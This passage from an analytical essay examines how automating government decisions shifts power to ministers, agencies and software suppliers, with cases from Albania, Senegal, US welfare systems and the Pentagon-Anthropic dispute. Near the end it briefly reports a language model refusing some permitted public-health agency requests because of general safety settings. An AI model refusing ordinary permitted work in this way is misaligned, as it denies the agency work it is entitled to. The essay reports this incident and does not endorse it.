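The model's developer also influences the result. Developers train language models to prefer some answers to others, for example by rewarding answers that human raters liked or that fit a set of written principles. These preferences can determine how the model answers questions the office left open, such as whether to be lenient with a claimant who missed a deadline through illness. Some developers publish their principles, but these are usually too general to show how a model will treat a particular case. If many agencies use the same model, one company's choices can influence decisions in all of them.

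Rules were vaguely worded before AI, as India's weight on "special problems" showed. Section 508 was also vague, but officials had to publish narrower criteria before any hospital could qualify. A language model, however, can apply a word like "serious" to thousands of cases without anyone defining it.

Instructions are also much easier to revise than laws or regulations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how an American agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, after processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. An official could change "serious need" to "urgent need" in an AI system's instructions in a minute. Quick revision is useful when the first wording works badly, but it also helps lobbies, especially if the people the new wording disadvantages never see it.

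The results can change even when the wording stays the same. Suppose the office funds every application that scores at least 70, and a new version of the model scores everything two points lower. Applicants who would have scored 70 or 71 now get nothing, as if the office had raised its threshold. Caputo argues that some model updates amount to amending the rule the system applies and should require a new legal process.

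The way an office questions a model can also affect the result. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compares how language models revise their probabilities in medical allocation during a conversation, after making a recommendation, with how they answer when asked afresh. It finds that the set-up affects their behaviour. An office that asks for a provisional ranking before supplying the medical reports might therefore get a different result from one that supplies everything at once.

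Legislators voted on Ghana's weights and Western Australia's floor. A parliament could approve the wording of a model's instructions in the same way, but the examples, the model version and the developer's training would still affect what that wording meant in practice.

### Does AI hide these choices or expose them?

Critics argue that AI makes value choices look neutral. If a hospital announced that it would offer extra nursing to the patients who cost most, it would have to defend that policy, but a "risk score" that selects the same patients sounds like a measurement. Cofone and Strandburg argue that designers and agencies have incentives to choose cheap or convenient stand-in measures when the errors harm other people. They can then cite trade secrets, or the risk that applicants will game the system, as reasons to keep the details private. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness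 theatre" for adjustments that improve the fairness figures on a college's dashboard while the burden of errors on students stays the same or gets worse.

Officials have always made these political choices, usually without writing them down. A caseworker who rejects doubtful claims is also applying a threshold, but probably couldn't state it as a number and may not apply it consistently. A written objective gives opponents something definite to criticise. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the source of the software's bias because they had its inputs, outputs and objective. Changing the target then removed most of the bias. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have been much harder. Caputo adds that AI could help courts and the public find the assumptions buried in long technical records.

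The hospital case supports part of each argument. It was no secret that the program predicted costs, since the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used programs, including this one. But the racial bias became apparent only when researchers compared the scores with patients' health. So writing an objective down exposes a choice only if someone also works out who loses from it.

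Even simple rules can involve political choices. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months. Anyone can understand the rule, but it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

The case for exposure is strongest for choices people can state in a sentence or a number, such as a target, a threshold or a scoring guide. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an agency can disclose a system's objectives even when nobody can fully explain its calculations. The case is weaker for the preferences a language model acquires in training, which even its developer can't list completely. A group that wants a hidden advantage would probably do better to influence the training records or examples than the published threshold. A mayor can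 calculate what a revised grant formula would cost the district, but would need to run both versions of a predictor or a language model to see the effect of a revision.

An investigator who can run the system can submit the same claim many times, changing only the name of the district, and check whether the answers differ. This is an advantage over investigating an official, who will remember the claim when it comes up again.

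## What has happened where governments have automated decisions?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system as minister for public procurement and said it would help to make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". More than a year later, there is no sign that the system has decided a tender. Other governments have gone further with less publicity, using software to select which firms to audit or which benefit claims to treat as fraud. Researchers have studied several of these systems, but they have mostly measured speed, revenue or mistakes and have seldom checked whether automation reduced favouritism.

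### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes its new job as assessing every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so the appointment looked symbolic from the start. Opposition members shouted and banged their fists when Rama presented Diella to parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

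Diella's actual work was more modest. Jakes reported in *Diella's creators accused of corruption* (New York Times, January 2026) that it helped people apply online for government services, after years in which they had paid bribes for documents and appointments. It would "soon" be able to summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. Online applications may well reduce petty bribery, since a citizen who never meets an official has nobody to pay, but they don't stop officials from steering large contracts to friends.

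Researchers could measure how much Diella has reduced corruption by comparing prices, numbers of bidders or the share of contracts going to a few firms before and after a purchasing office adopted the system. Jakes writes that nobody can measure this because Diella's makers designed it to prevent corruption and not to detect it, but that would not rule out such a comparison. The obstacle is that there has been nothing to compare. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government news release, the economy minister described bringing AI into public purchasing as a goal for the autumn of the following year. It is therefore hard to know what to make of a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations, which Jakes quotes as crediting the AI minister with more impartial purchasing decisions.

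### The case against the agency's leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and controls it, along with much of the government's other digital infrastructure. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the house arrest of the agency's director and deputy director. They linked the two officials to a criminal organisation that allegedly used intimidation to manipulate tenders.

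IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises reporting on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders in a criminal group's favour and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have also charged two owners of technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of property, vehicles and money worth more than €40 million. By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the allegations remained unproven.

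Albania's High Court has since relaxed the restrictions on the former director. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported in October 2026 that she no longer had to stay at home, but had to report to the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country. The investigation was continuing.

The investigation matters because the agency under investigation controls Diella, the software meant to prevent corruption in tenders. An official who wanted to help a bidder would no longer need to bribe a panel of evaluators if a colleague could adjust how the system assessed the bids. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told Jakes that only time would tell whether such manipulation was a real danger, and noted that the government had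 not interfered in the investigation.

Some of the alleged methods would have worked even if the software had scored every bid correctly. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

### What Albania announced in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model in which a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, plans and carries out purchases for ministries. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Days earlier, a headline in 24 Orë's *Rama* had described his aim as purchasing run entirely through AI. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*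 reports that Diella introduced the model in a video message. The public broadcaster added that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

Under the plan, Diella will compile a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms will no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. This could reduce favouritism a little, because officials can use a missing certificate as an excuse to reject a bidder they don't want. Diella is also supposed to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. Rama said it was still being prepared for these tasks, and that work on the new electronic system was about to begin.

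Even when a human makes the final decision, whoever writes the specification can influence who wins. If a ministry's specification for printers requires 62 pages a minute and only one supplier's machines can print that fast, an honest official has no real choice. Laffont and Tirole showed how a buyer can favour a bidder through the weights in a scoring system, and a specification can do this more crudely. If Diella drafts specifications from old tenders, it may also reproduce the favouritism in them. Central purchasing takes specifications away from dozens of offices that might each have a favourite supplier, but it also leaves suppliers with fewer people to persuade.

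Rama offered several figures to show that purchasing had already improved. Procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. Contracts that attracted only one bid were 23% of the total in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Neither figure reflects Diella's work, but both could serve as a baseline for judging it later. That baseline would be incomplete, because a rigged tender can have several bidders and look competitive. Nobody can measure whether Diella affects favouritism in purchasing until it handles tenders.

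### Who should choose the firms to audit?

Senegal provides much better evidence, because its tax authority used an algorithm and its own inspectors side by side to choose which firms to audit. Until 2017 inspectors chose all of them. They had some rules of thumb, such as leaving out small firms and those audited recently, but no formula. In *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2018), a presentation of the planned research, the economist Pierre Bachas wrote that discretion lets inspectors use what they have learned informally about a firm but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

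In the study reported in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), each tax unit chose half of the firms for full audits and the algorithm chose the other half. In a full audit, a team spends up to several weeks at the firm's premises. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, inspectors chose 45% of their cases, the algorithm chose 45%, and the researchers drew the remaining 10% at random.

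The algorithm was a simple formula that scored firms on two kinds of warning sign. One was a discrepancy between a firm's tax return and other records of its business, such as declared sales of 100 million CFA francs when the treasury alone had paid it 150 million. The other was an anomaly, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The algorithm ranked firms within comparable groups and picked those with the highest scores. The researchers avoided machine learning partly because inspectors could understand a formula and partly because there were few records of past audits to learn from.

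*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax audits selected by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective.

The size of the gap is rather uncertain. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) put the algorithm's shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The 2022 version found that, among audits that inspectors started, the payments demanded from firms were statistically equivalent under the two methods. World Bank reviewers later reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026, in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). This rules out most calculation mistakes but doesn't show which way of analysing the data is best. In every version, the algorithm did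 not beat the inspectors overall.

Part of the explanation is that inspectors picked bigger firms, whose reported revenues were 50% to 80% higher on average in the 2022 analysis. If two firms hide a tenth of their tax, the larger one yields more money. The algorithm also lacked data, because customs records, state payments and reports from trading partners covered only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 analysis, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion where such records existed, and less likely where they didn't. The later paper found that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

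Inspectors also carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm chose, which explains another part of the gap. As an invented example, if they completed 80% of their own cases and 63% of the algorithm's, and every completed audit found the same amount, the algorithm's cases would bring in 21% less in total. To reach a shortfall of 47%, the algorithm's completed audits would also have to find about a third less each. At these completion rates, audits that never happened would account for less than half of the gap.

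### Did the algorithm reduce corruption?

The study, one of the few direct tests of whether an algorithm reduces corruption, found that it did not. An obvious reason is that the algorithm chose which firms to audit, but the same inspectors still audited them. An inspector can take a bribe to overlook unpaid tax no matter who picked the firm. Taking away the inspectors' choice of firm only stops them from selling protection from an audit or threatening a particular firm with one.

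Bribery is also hard to measure. The 2018 plan included a survey of firms with a list experiment, which estimates how many firms have paid bribes without asking any of them to admit it. Researchers give half the firms a list of harmless statements and ask how many are true. The other half get the same list plus a statement about paying a bribe. If the average answers are 1.8 and 2.0, about 20% of firms have probably paid a bribe, but the researchers can't tell which ones.

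Protecting respondents' privacy in this way makes the estimates less precise. The researchers surveyed about 750 firms. Suppose the firms were divided equally between the two lists, and between inspectors' cases and the algorithm's, and that answers had a standard deviation of 1. The estimated difference in bribery between the two kinds of audit would then have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. Such a survey could miss a fall in bribery from 30% of audits to 15%. If the conclusion about corruption rests mainly on this method, it is safer to say that the algorithm didn't come close to eliminating bribery than that it had no effect.

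An inspector can also show political favouritism without taking a bribe, for example by sparing a party donor. To look for this, one could list the firms that score as high risks every year but that inspectors never choose, and check whether their owners have political ties. The same check is worth making for firms whose audits inspectors left undone. The researchers see their results as consistent with inspectors' expertise, and an expert would reasonably skip a case that looked worthless. But leaving an audit undone also overrides the decision to select that firm, and nobody has to sign for it. If the skipped firms turned out to be politically connected, favouritism would have moved from the choice of cases to the choice of which ones to finish.

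The researchers also tested a gentler use of the algorithm, giving inspectors the main warning signs and the detailed records behind them for some randomly chosen desk audits. In the 2022 analysis, this information made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found. Information alone may therefore help where the concern is neglected cases rather than poor detection.

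### When software knows more than officials

Another study from Senegal, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), compared officials' property tax valuations with an algorithm's and found the algorithm's more accurate and fairer. People who owed the same amount did not mind whether an official or an algorithm had decided it.

The results probably differ from those for tax audits because the tasks differ. Much of what determines a building's value is visible from the street or recorded somewhere, and one rule can treat similar buildings alike. A firm that evades tax tries to hide the relevant facts, so an inspector's hunches are more useful.

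Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that officials did worse than the algorithm because they had limited knowledge, not because they colluded with owners. The algorithm made taxation fairer, but there was apparently little favouritism for it to remove, so the study does not show that automation defeats corruption.

Automation can also remove useful discretion. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied environmental enforcement in Peru, where managers normally decide which analyst handles a case. Automating that choice reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Suggesting a completion date for each case, while managers still chose the analysts, raised the share by about four points.

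A manager who can assign hard cases to good analysts can also assign a friend's case to a lenient one. Automatic assignment would make that harder, but a count of cases finished on time wouldn't show this benefit. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 cases a year, 20 of which involve firms that managers would like to protect. A drop of five percentage points in the on-time rate would mean 50 more late cases. Whether 20 honestly handled cases justify those delays depends on how much damage the protected firms do, which the study didn't set out to measure.

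### How American welfare systems change after launch

These comparisons all cover short periods, but a system may run for many years. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) follows six American systems over time and asks whether each came to support or control the people it dealt with. In a support-oriented system, the state bears the consequences of mistakes, for example by helping someone who would have managed without help. In a control-oriented system, the recipient bears them, for example by losing a benefit after a false accusation.

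Dedyaev scored each system at two or three points in time on six features: how its actual function compared with its declared one, how well appeals worked, whether the law tied people's rights to the system, how much humans supervised it, what success the agency reported, and who bore the consequences of errors. The evidence came from 52 documents, including court records, audits and news reports.

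| System | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Detects fraud in unemployment benefits | Became a system of automatic accusations, until courts and legislators intervened |
| New York | Detects fraud in unemployment benefits | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent |
| HealthChoice Illinois | Assigns people on Medicaid, the health programme for those on low incomes, to insurance plans | Spread statewide, to about 80% of recipients |
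| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Scores reports about children's welfare | Outside researchers evaluated it repeatedly, and officials later reported more on support |
| Washington State | Finds young people leaving foster care who need help | Two laws moved it towards support |
| Los Angeles County | Finds people at risk of homelessness | Stayed oriented towards support |

Michigan's is the most serious case. After the state launched MiDAS in 2013, the system attributed fraud to about 40,000 people, and appeals became practically inaccessible. Although one administrative decision had started it, undoing it took a legal settlement and a change in the law in 2017, a state supreme court ruling in 2022 that victims could seek damages, and a US$20 million settlement in 2024, equivalent to about US$500 for each person accused.

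New York's system changed less visibly. The state's labour department announced that it had prevented more than US$36 billion of fraud, but it couldn't document the figure for the state comptroller's auditors and refused to give them the data. The written appeals procedure stayed the same, but in practice appellants were presumed guilty, the department could find fraud without proving intent, and claimants had trouble reaching staff. One chamber of the legislature passed a bill to intervene, but the other never voted on it.

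Dedyaev attributes this drift to what politicians can count. An agency can put money saved and frauds detected into a budget request, but it can't count the families it kept from going hungry unless someone builds a way to estimate the number. Los Angeles County built one with the help of an affiliated research laboratory, which may be one reason its system didn't drift.

### Who pays for a false accusation

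The threshold for an accusation follows from the same arithmetic as the threshold for granting a claim, except that the agency may not bear the full cost of its mistakes. Let *S* be what it saves by stopping a fraudulent payment, *C* the harm done by a false accusation, and *k* the share of that harm it bears. It then gains from accusing anyone whose chance of having committed fraud, *p*, satisfies

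*p* > *kC* / (*kC* + *S*).

Suppose a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one prevents. An agency that bears the whole cost of its false accusations should accuse only people who are at least 80% likely to be guilty. If it bears a quarter of the cost, the threshold falls to 50%. If only one wrongly accused person in twenty wins full compensation, the agency's share of the cost, *k*, is 0.05 and the threshold falls to about 17%, so most people accused near that threshold would be innocent.

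A government can therefore change what a system achieves without changing its target variable, weights or written purpose, for example by making appeals slower. This kind of change is much harder to follow than the revisions to grant formulas in Ghana or India, because there is no old and new version to compare.

It isn't clear that any of this is political capture. People claiming benefits lost out, and agencies gained savings to report. In Michigan, penalties also went into a fund whose growth officials presented as an achievement, so the state had a financial interest in accusing people. But Dedyaev doesn't identify a narrow group that sought the change, and none of the six features records whether claimants were treated differently because of their politics or home districts. Ordinary budget pressure is enough to explain why the burden of mistakes shifted to claimants.

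The claim that systems drift easily towards control and return only at great cost is also weaker than the Michigan case suggests. Dedyaev chose the six systems because each illustrated a part of the theory, so they can't show how common drift is. A single researcher did all the scoring, and quiet changes leave fewer documents than scandals do. Michigan is the only system for which the full cost of a reversal is known. Washington moved towards support through two ordinary laws, in 2018 and 2022, the second of which brought extra money, and this looks more like routine politics than a rescue. The designers of Washington's system had also written down in advance which kind of mistake they would accept, which gave legislators something definite to defend.

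Favouritism can be harder to challenge in systems that offer help. In Los Angeles and Washington, a low score takes nothing away from anyone, so there is no decision to appeal against. Early assessments suggest that the Los Angeles programme substantially reduced homelessness, although researchers have yet to publish the main experiment. But if its model favoured neighbourhoods with influential politicians, the people it missed elsewhere would have no letter of refusal to show a lawyer, whereas the people Michigan wrongly accused at least knew of the accusation.

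## Who gains control when software replaces many officials?

An official who handles cases one at a time can take a bribe or favour a friend, but can also refuse or report an improper order. Replacing hundreds of such officials with software removes many chances for small favours, but leaves fewer people who could object to a large one. Michigan's fraud software, for example, could accuse people without a caseworker's agreement.

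### How discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two areas of Dutch government. The officials who awarded student grants used to have wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide the student didn't need a grant.

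The agency gradually automated its decisions on students' applications from the mid-1960s. At first computers stored records and printed decisions, but automating each step forced the agency to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

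Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a speeding driver might deal with a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, who could all consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent a fixed fine. Prosecutors could once reduce the fine if a driver proved a road sign had been missing, but the new law didn't allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, after Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of discretion. In what they call a system-level bureaucracy, that discretion passes to software designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means and how to turn a law into a decision tree. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in their own reading of the rule on travel expenses, and a court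 later rejected that reading. Their mistake affected more students than a single caseworker's would have, because the system applied it to everyone.

Connecting databases also involves political choices. If the grant office takes its income figures from the tax authority, both need the same definition of income, and some families can lose their grants if that definition changes. Bovens and Zouridis found that Dutch politicians approved the new laws and the spending on computers but never explicitly debated whether they wanted the transformation as a whole.

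The change had benefits. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies, which found that legal quality rose sharply when software fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of the problem and officials trusted it too much. Their argument applies to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed laws, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In 2020, they and Marlies van Eck extended the argument to organisations that use data science. Language models could make it apply more widely still, because they can process written files that don't fit a decision tree.

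Officials can keep some discretion after automation. Senegal's tax inspectors could still leave audits undone after an algorithm had chosen the firms. The Dutch designers had more power because no official stood between their software and the citizen. The study shows that they had this power, but not that a minister or lobby used it to favour anyone.

### How many people would have to stay silent?

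Suppose a minister wants an agency to favour claims from loyal districts. Each person whose help the minister needs has a chance *r* of refusing or reporting the order. If *n* people decide independently, and one objection is enough to stop the scheme, it escapes with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If each person's chance of objecting, *r*, is 2%, a scheme that needs 200 officials has about a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of meeting no objection. That chance rises to about 90% (0.98⁵) if the scheme needs only five system designers. For the five designers to be as good a safeguard as the 200 officials, each would need about a 55% chance of objecting.

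These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Escapes 200 officials | Escapes five designers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a 2% chance of objecting | 1.8% | 90% |
| Only half of those who object tell anyone | 13% | 95% |
| Each person has a 0.2% chance of objecting | 67% | 99% |
| Officials work in ten offices and copy the head of their office | 82% | 90% |
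| An auditor finds 70% of improper changes to the software | 1.8% | 27% |

The second row matters because an official who quietly refuses protects only their own cases, and the scheme continues elsewhere unless somebody reports it. In the fourth row, 200 officials make only ten independent decisions, so they are little better than the five designers. Real offices probably fall between the first and fourth rows, since colleagues talk to each other and most people follow instructions that look official. A minister can also choose whom to ask, and five loyal designers are easier to find than 200 loyal officials.

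Software has an advantage in the last row. A change to a central threshold can leave a dated record of what changed and who changed it, while a manager's hint over lunch leaves no record. An auditor would have to find about 98% of improper changes to match the protection of 200 independent officials, but one who found far fewer would still help a lot. The auditor needs access to the record, however, and an agency may refuse it, as New York's labour department did with its fraud data.

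The calculation also treats officials only as a safeguard, but they can be corrupt themselves. Suppose 2% of the 200 officials sell favours. If each official handles 500 of the agency's 100,000 cases a year, these four could corrupt up to 2,000. Software might prevent all of this corruption, but one improper change to the software could affect all 100,000 cases. Automation could therefore reduce favouritism in most years but make the worst year far worse.

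### What a new government inherits

A minister who wants 200 caseworkers to be stricter has to persuade or replace them. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a new government will have appointed only about a third of them after four years (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). A new threshold in the software can apply to every case on the day someone enters it.

The same speed helps a government undo its predecessor's favouritism. A programmer can remove a bonus for one party's districts in an afternoon, whereas officials who learned to favour those districts may keep doing so for decades. Whether quick changes are dangerous depends on who can make them and whether anyone else has to agree.

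Much therefore depends on where a government writes down the objective. Western Australia's guaranteed share of sales tax is set in law, so a new federal government would need parliament to remove it. If a law only tells an agency to help people in "serious need", and the software's settings define that term, a new minister may be able to change the definition without a vote. Such a setting lacks the protection that McCubbins and colleagues saw in laws that are hard to change. Peterson (2026) argues more broadly, in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, that codified review, which helps overseers check today's officials, can also serve a successor acting in bad faith.

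A successor may also inherit emergency powers that became permanent, such as New York's fraud detection. But the danger of a partisan successor is still an inference from how such systems work.

### When buying software sets policy

The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, even though they treat the purchase as ordinary procurement. The colleges that bought dropout software, for example, also bought the vendor's choice of target. A regulation defining which students need help would probably attract public comment, while a software contract that does the same might attract comment only from rival vendors.

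A supplier's influence depends partly on how easily the agency could switch to another. If switching would cost 20 million, the agency has a financial reason to tolerate any unwanted change that does less than 20 million of harm. Switching costs more once the agency has dismissed the caseworkers who could have done the work by hand. Building the system inside government avoids this dependence but not the risk of capture, as suggested by the unproven charges against the heads of the agency that built Albania's Diella system.

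The way a contract pays the supplier can also become part of the objective. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, announced a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). From January 2026, technology companies would use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some knee operations, and would earn a share of the spending they avoided. The pilot did not change what Medicare covers. Only a licensed clinician could refuse a request, and the companies' pay also depended on measures of quality.

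To see how the pay could matter, let *V* be the price of a treatment, *s* the company's share of the savings, *a* the chance that an appeal overturns a refusal, and *c* what an overturned refusal costs the company. Refusing is more profitable than approving when (1 − *a*)*sV* > *ac*, which means

*a* < *sV* / (*sV* + *c*).

Suppose the treatment costs US$10,000, the company's share is 10% and an overturned refusal costs it US$500. The company then gains from refusing any request with less than a 67% chance of succeeding on appeal. Few patients may appeal, which lowers *a* even for requests that clearly deserve approval. Raising *c* would weaken the incentive to refuse, and so would paying the company a fixed fee for each review.

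Physicians have the opposite incentive, because Medicare pays them for each service they provide, and some of those services do patients little good. They also influence the prices of their own work through Medicare's fee committee. Under WISeR, the review companies have a financial interest in refusing services that others provide. The payment terms give the companies a motive and an opportunity to refuse too many requests, but don't show that they do so. Medicare could test this by randomly assigning similar requests to these companies or to reviewers on fixed pay, then comparing how often each group refused requests and how often appeals succeeded.

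### Buying a neutral model

A government can also use its contracts to influence what suppliers build. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier pays to remove the model. The White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order in December 2025.

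The order responds to a reasonable concern that a developer could give thousands of officials a model with a political slant no voter had approved. Rules against hidden slants in any direction would help.

But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of policies that Trump opposes, as its example of ideological dogma. A later president could keep the same contract terms and choose a different example. Suppliers wanting to keep their contracts might then adjust their models to suit each administration, and those changes might also affect their other customers. Because the order exempts judgements that users request, agencies can also give a model their own political instructions. The order therefore limits the supplier's influence more than the government's.

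None of this shows that officials have used the rules to favour their party. Uneven enforcement would be better evidence, for example if agencies repeatedly cancelled contracts over slants in one direction but ignored equally strong slants in the other.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts brought the question of who controls a model to court. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The facts below come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

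In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract in the department include an "any lawful use" clause. Both sides were using contract terms to settle questions that a legislature might have decided.

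Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for threats such as sabotage.

The Pentagon's main concern was that a private company could interfere with military decisions. In an internal memorandum, an under secretary warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The under secretary later said Anthropic had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objected to a supplier holding "a private veto over lawful operations".

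Anthropic was concerned that the government could use its buying power to remove limits the company considered essential and punish it for objecting. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that other American businesses now face the same risk if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

### What the courts found

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The company also could not see what officials asked the model, so its limits on use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model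 and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September in a case about a parallel designation under another law. The judges voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. They held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the judges who later formed the majority put less weight on the fear of remote interference. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that one of them, Gregory Katsas, set aside the idea of a "kill switch" and stressed that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

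Anthropic's victory in California did not remove the designation that the appeals court upheld, because the cases concern different designations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

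### What the dispute shows about suppliers

The California findings suggest that a supplier's main influence over a model like the Pentagon's comes before delivery. Anthropic trained the model, and each upgrade meant replacing it with a new one. The department could test every version before using it, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. In 2025 Anthropic's general safety choices led the commercial version of Claude to refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had caused it deliberately.

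A welfare office might depend on its supplier more than the Pentagon does. The commercial version of Anthropic's model has safeguards that can detect activity the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervene, while the model is in use. The government version only records risk scores, which the company can't see. An office that uses the commercial version therefore gives Anthropic a form of control that the Pentagon avoided.

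If software replaces thousands of analysts, some of whom might have refused to spy on fellow citizens, the software's supplier may be one of the few parties left that could refuse. But a supplier is a poor substitute for many independent officials. It is a single decision-maker with commercial interests, voters did not choose it, and it could refuse for bad reasons as easily as good ones. A government can also replace it with a more compliant competitor. During the dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

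Officials may object less often than one would hope. After Trump's order on 27 February, about a dozen agencies moved to block or drop Anthropic's products, several of them within days. The court later found the order unlawful, but it may not have looked improper to officials who were told to change software suppliers. Their compliance is weak evidence of how they would react to an order to cheat claimants, but it shows how quickly an instruction from the top can spread through many offices.

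The California court's finding of retaliation is the strongest evidence here that politicians misused their power over suppliers. If the finding is right, they used a purchasing decision to punish a critic rather than to protect national security. The appeals court upheld the parallel designation, so the legal question remains open. Neither case shows that the government used a model to favour its supporters, or that Anthropic set its limits to gain a commercial advantage.

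### Ministers, agencies and suppliers compared

Each group controls a different part of an automated decision.

| | What they can change | What limits them | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Purpose, budget and contract terms | Parliament, courts and officials who object | A disputed finding of retaliation against a supplier, but no proven use of AI to favour voters |
| Agencies | Thresholds, instructions and appeals | Ministers, auditors and courts | Heavy costs for claimants in Michigan, but no narrow group that sought them |
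| Suppliers | Training, target variables and new versions | Tests, contracts and competitors | Biased or unsuitable results, but no proof that a supplier intended them |

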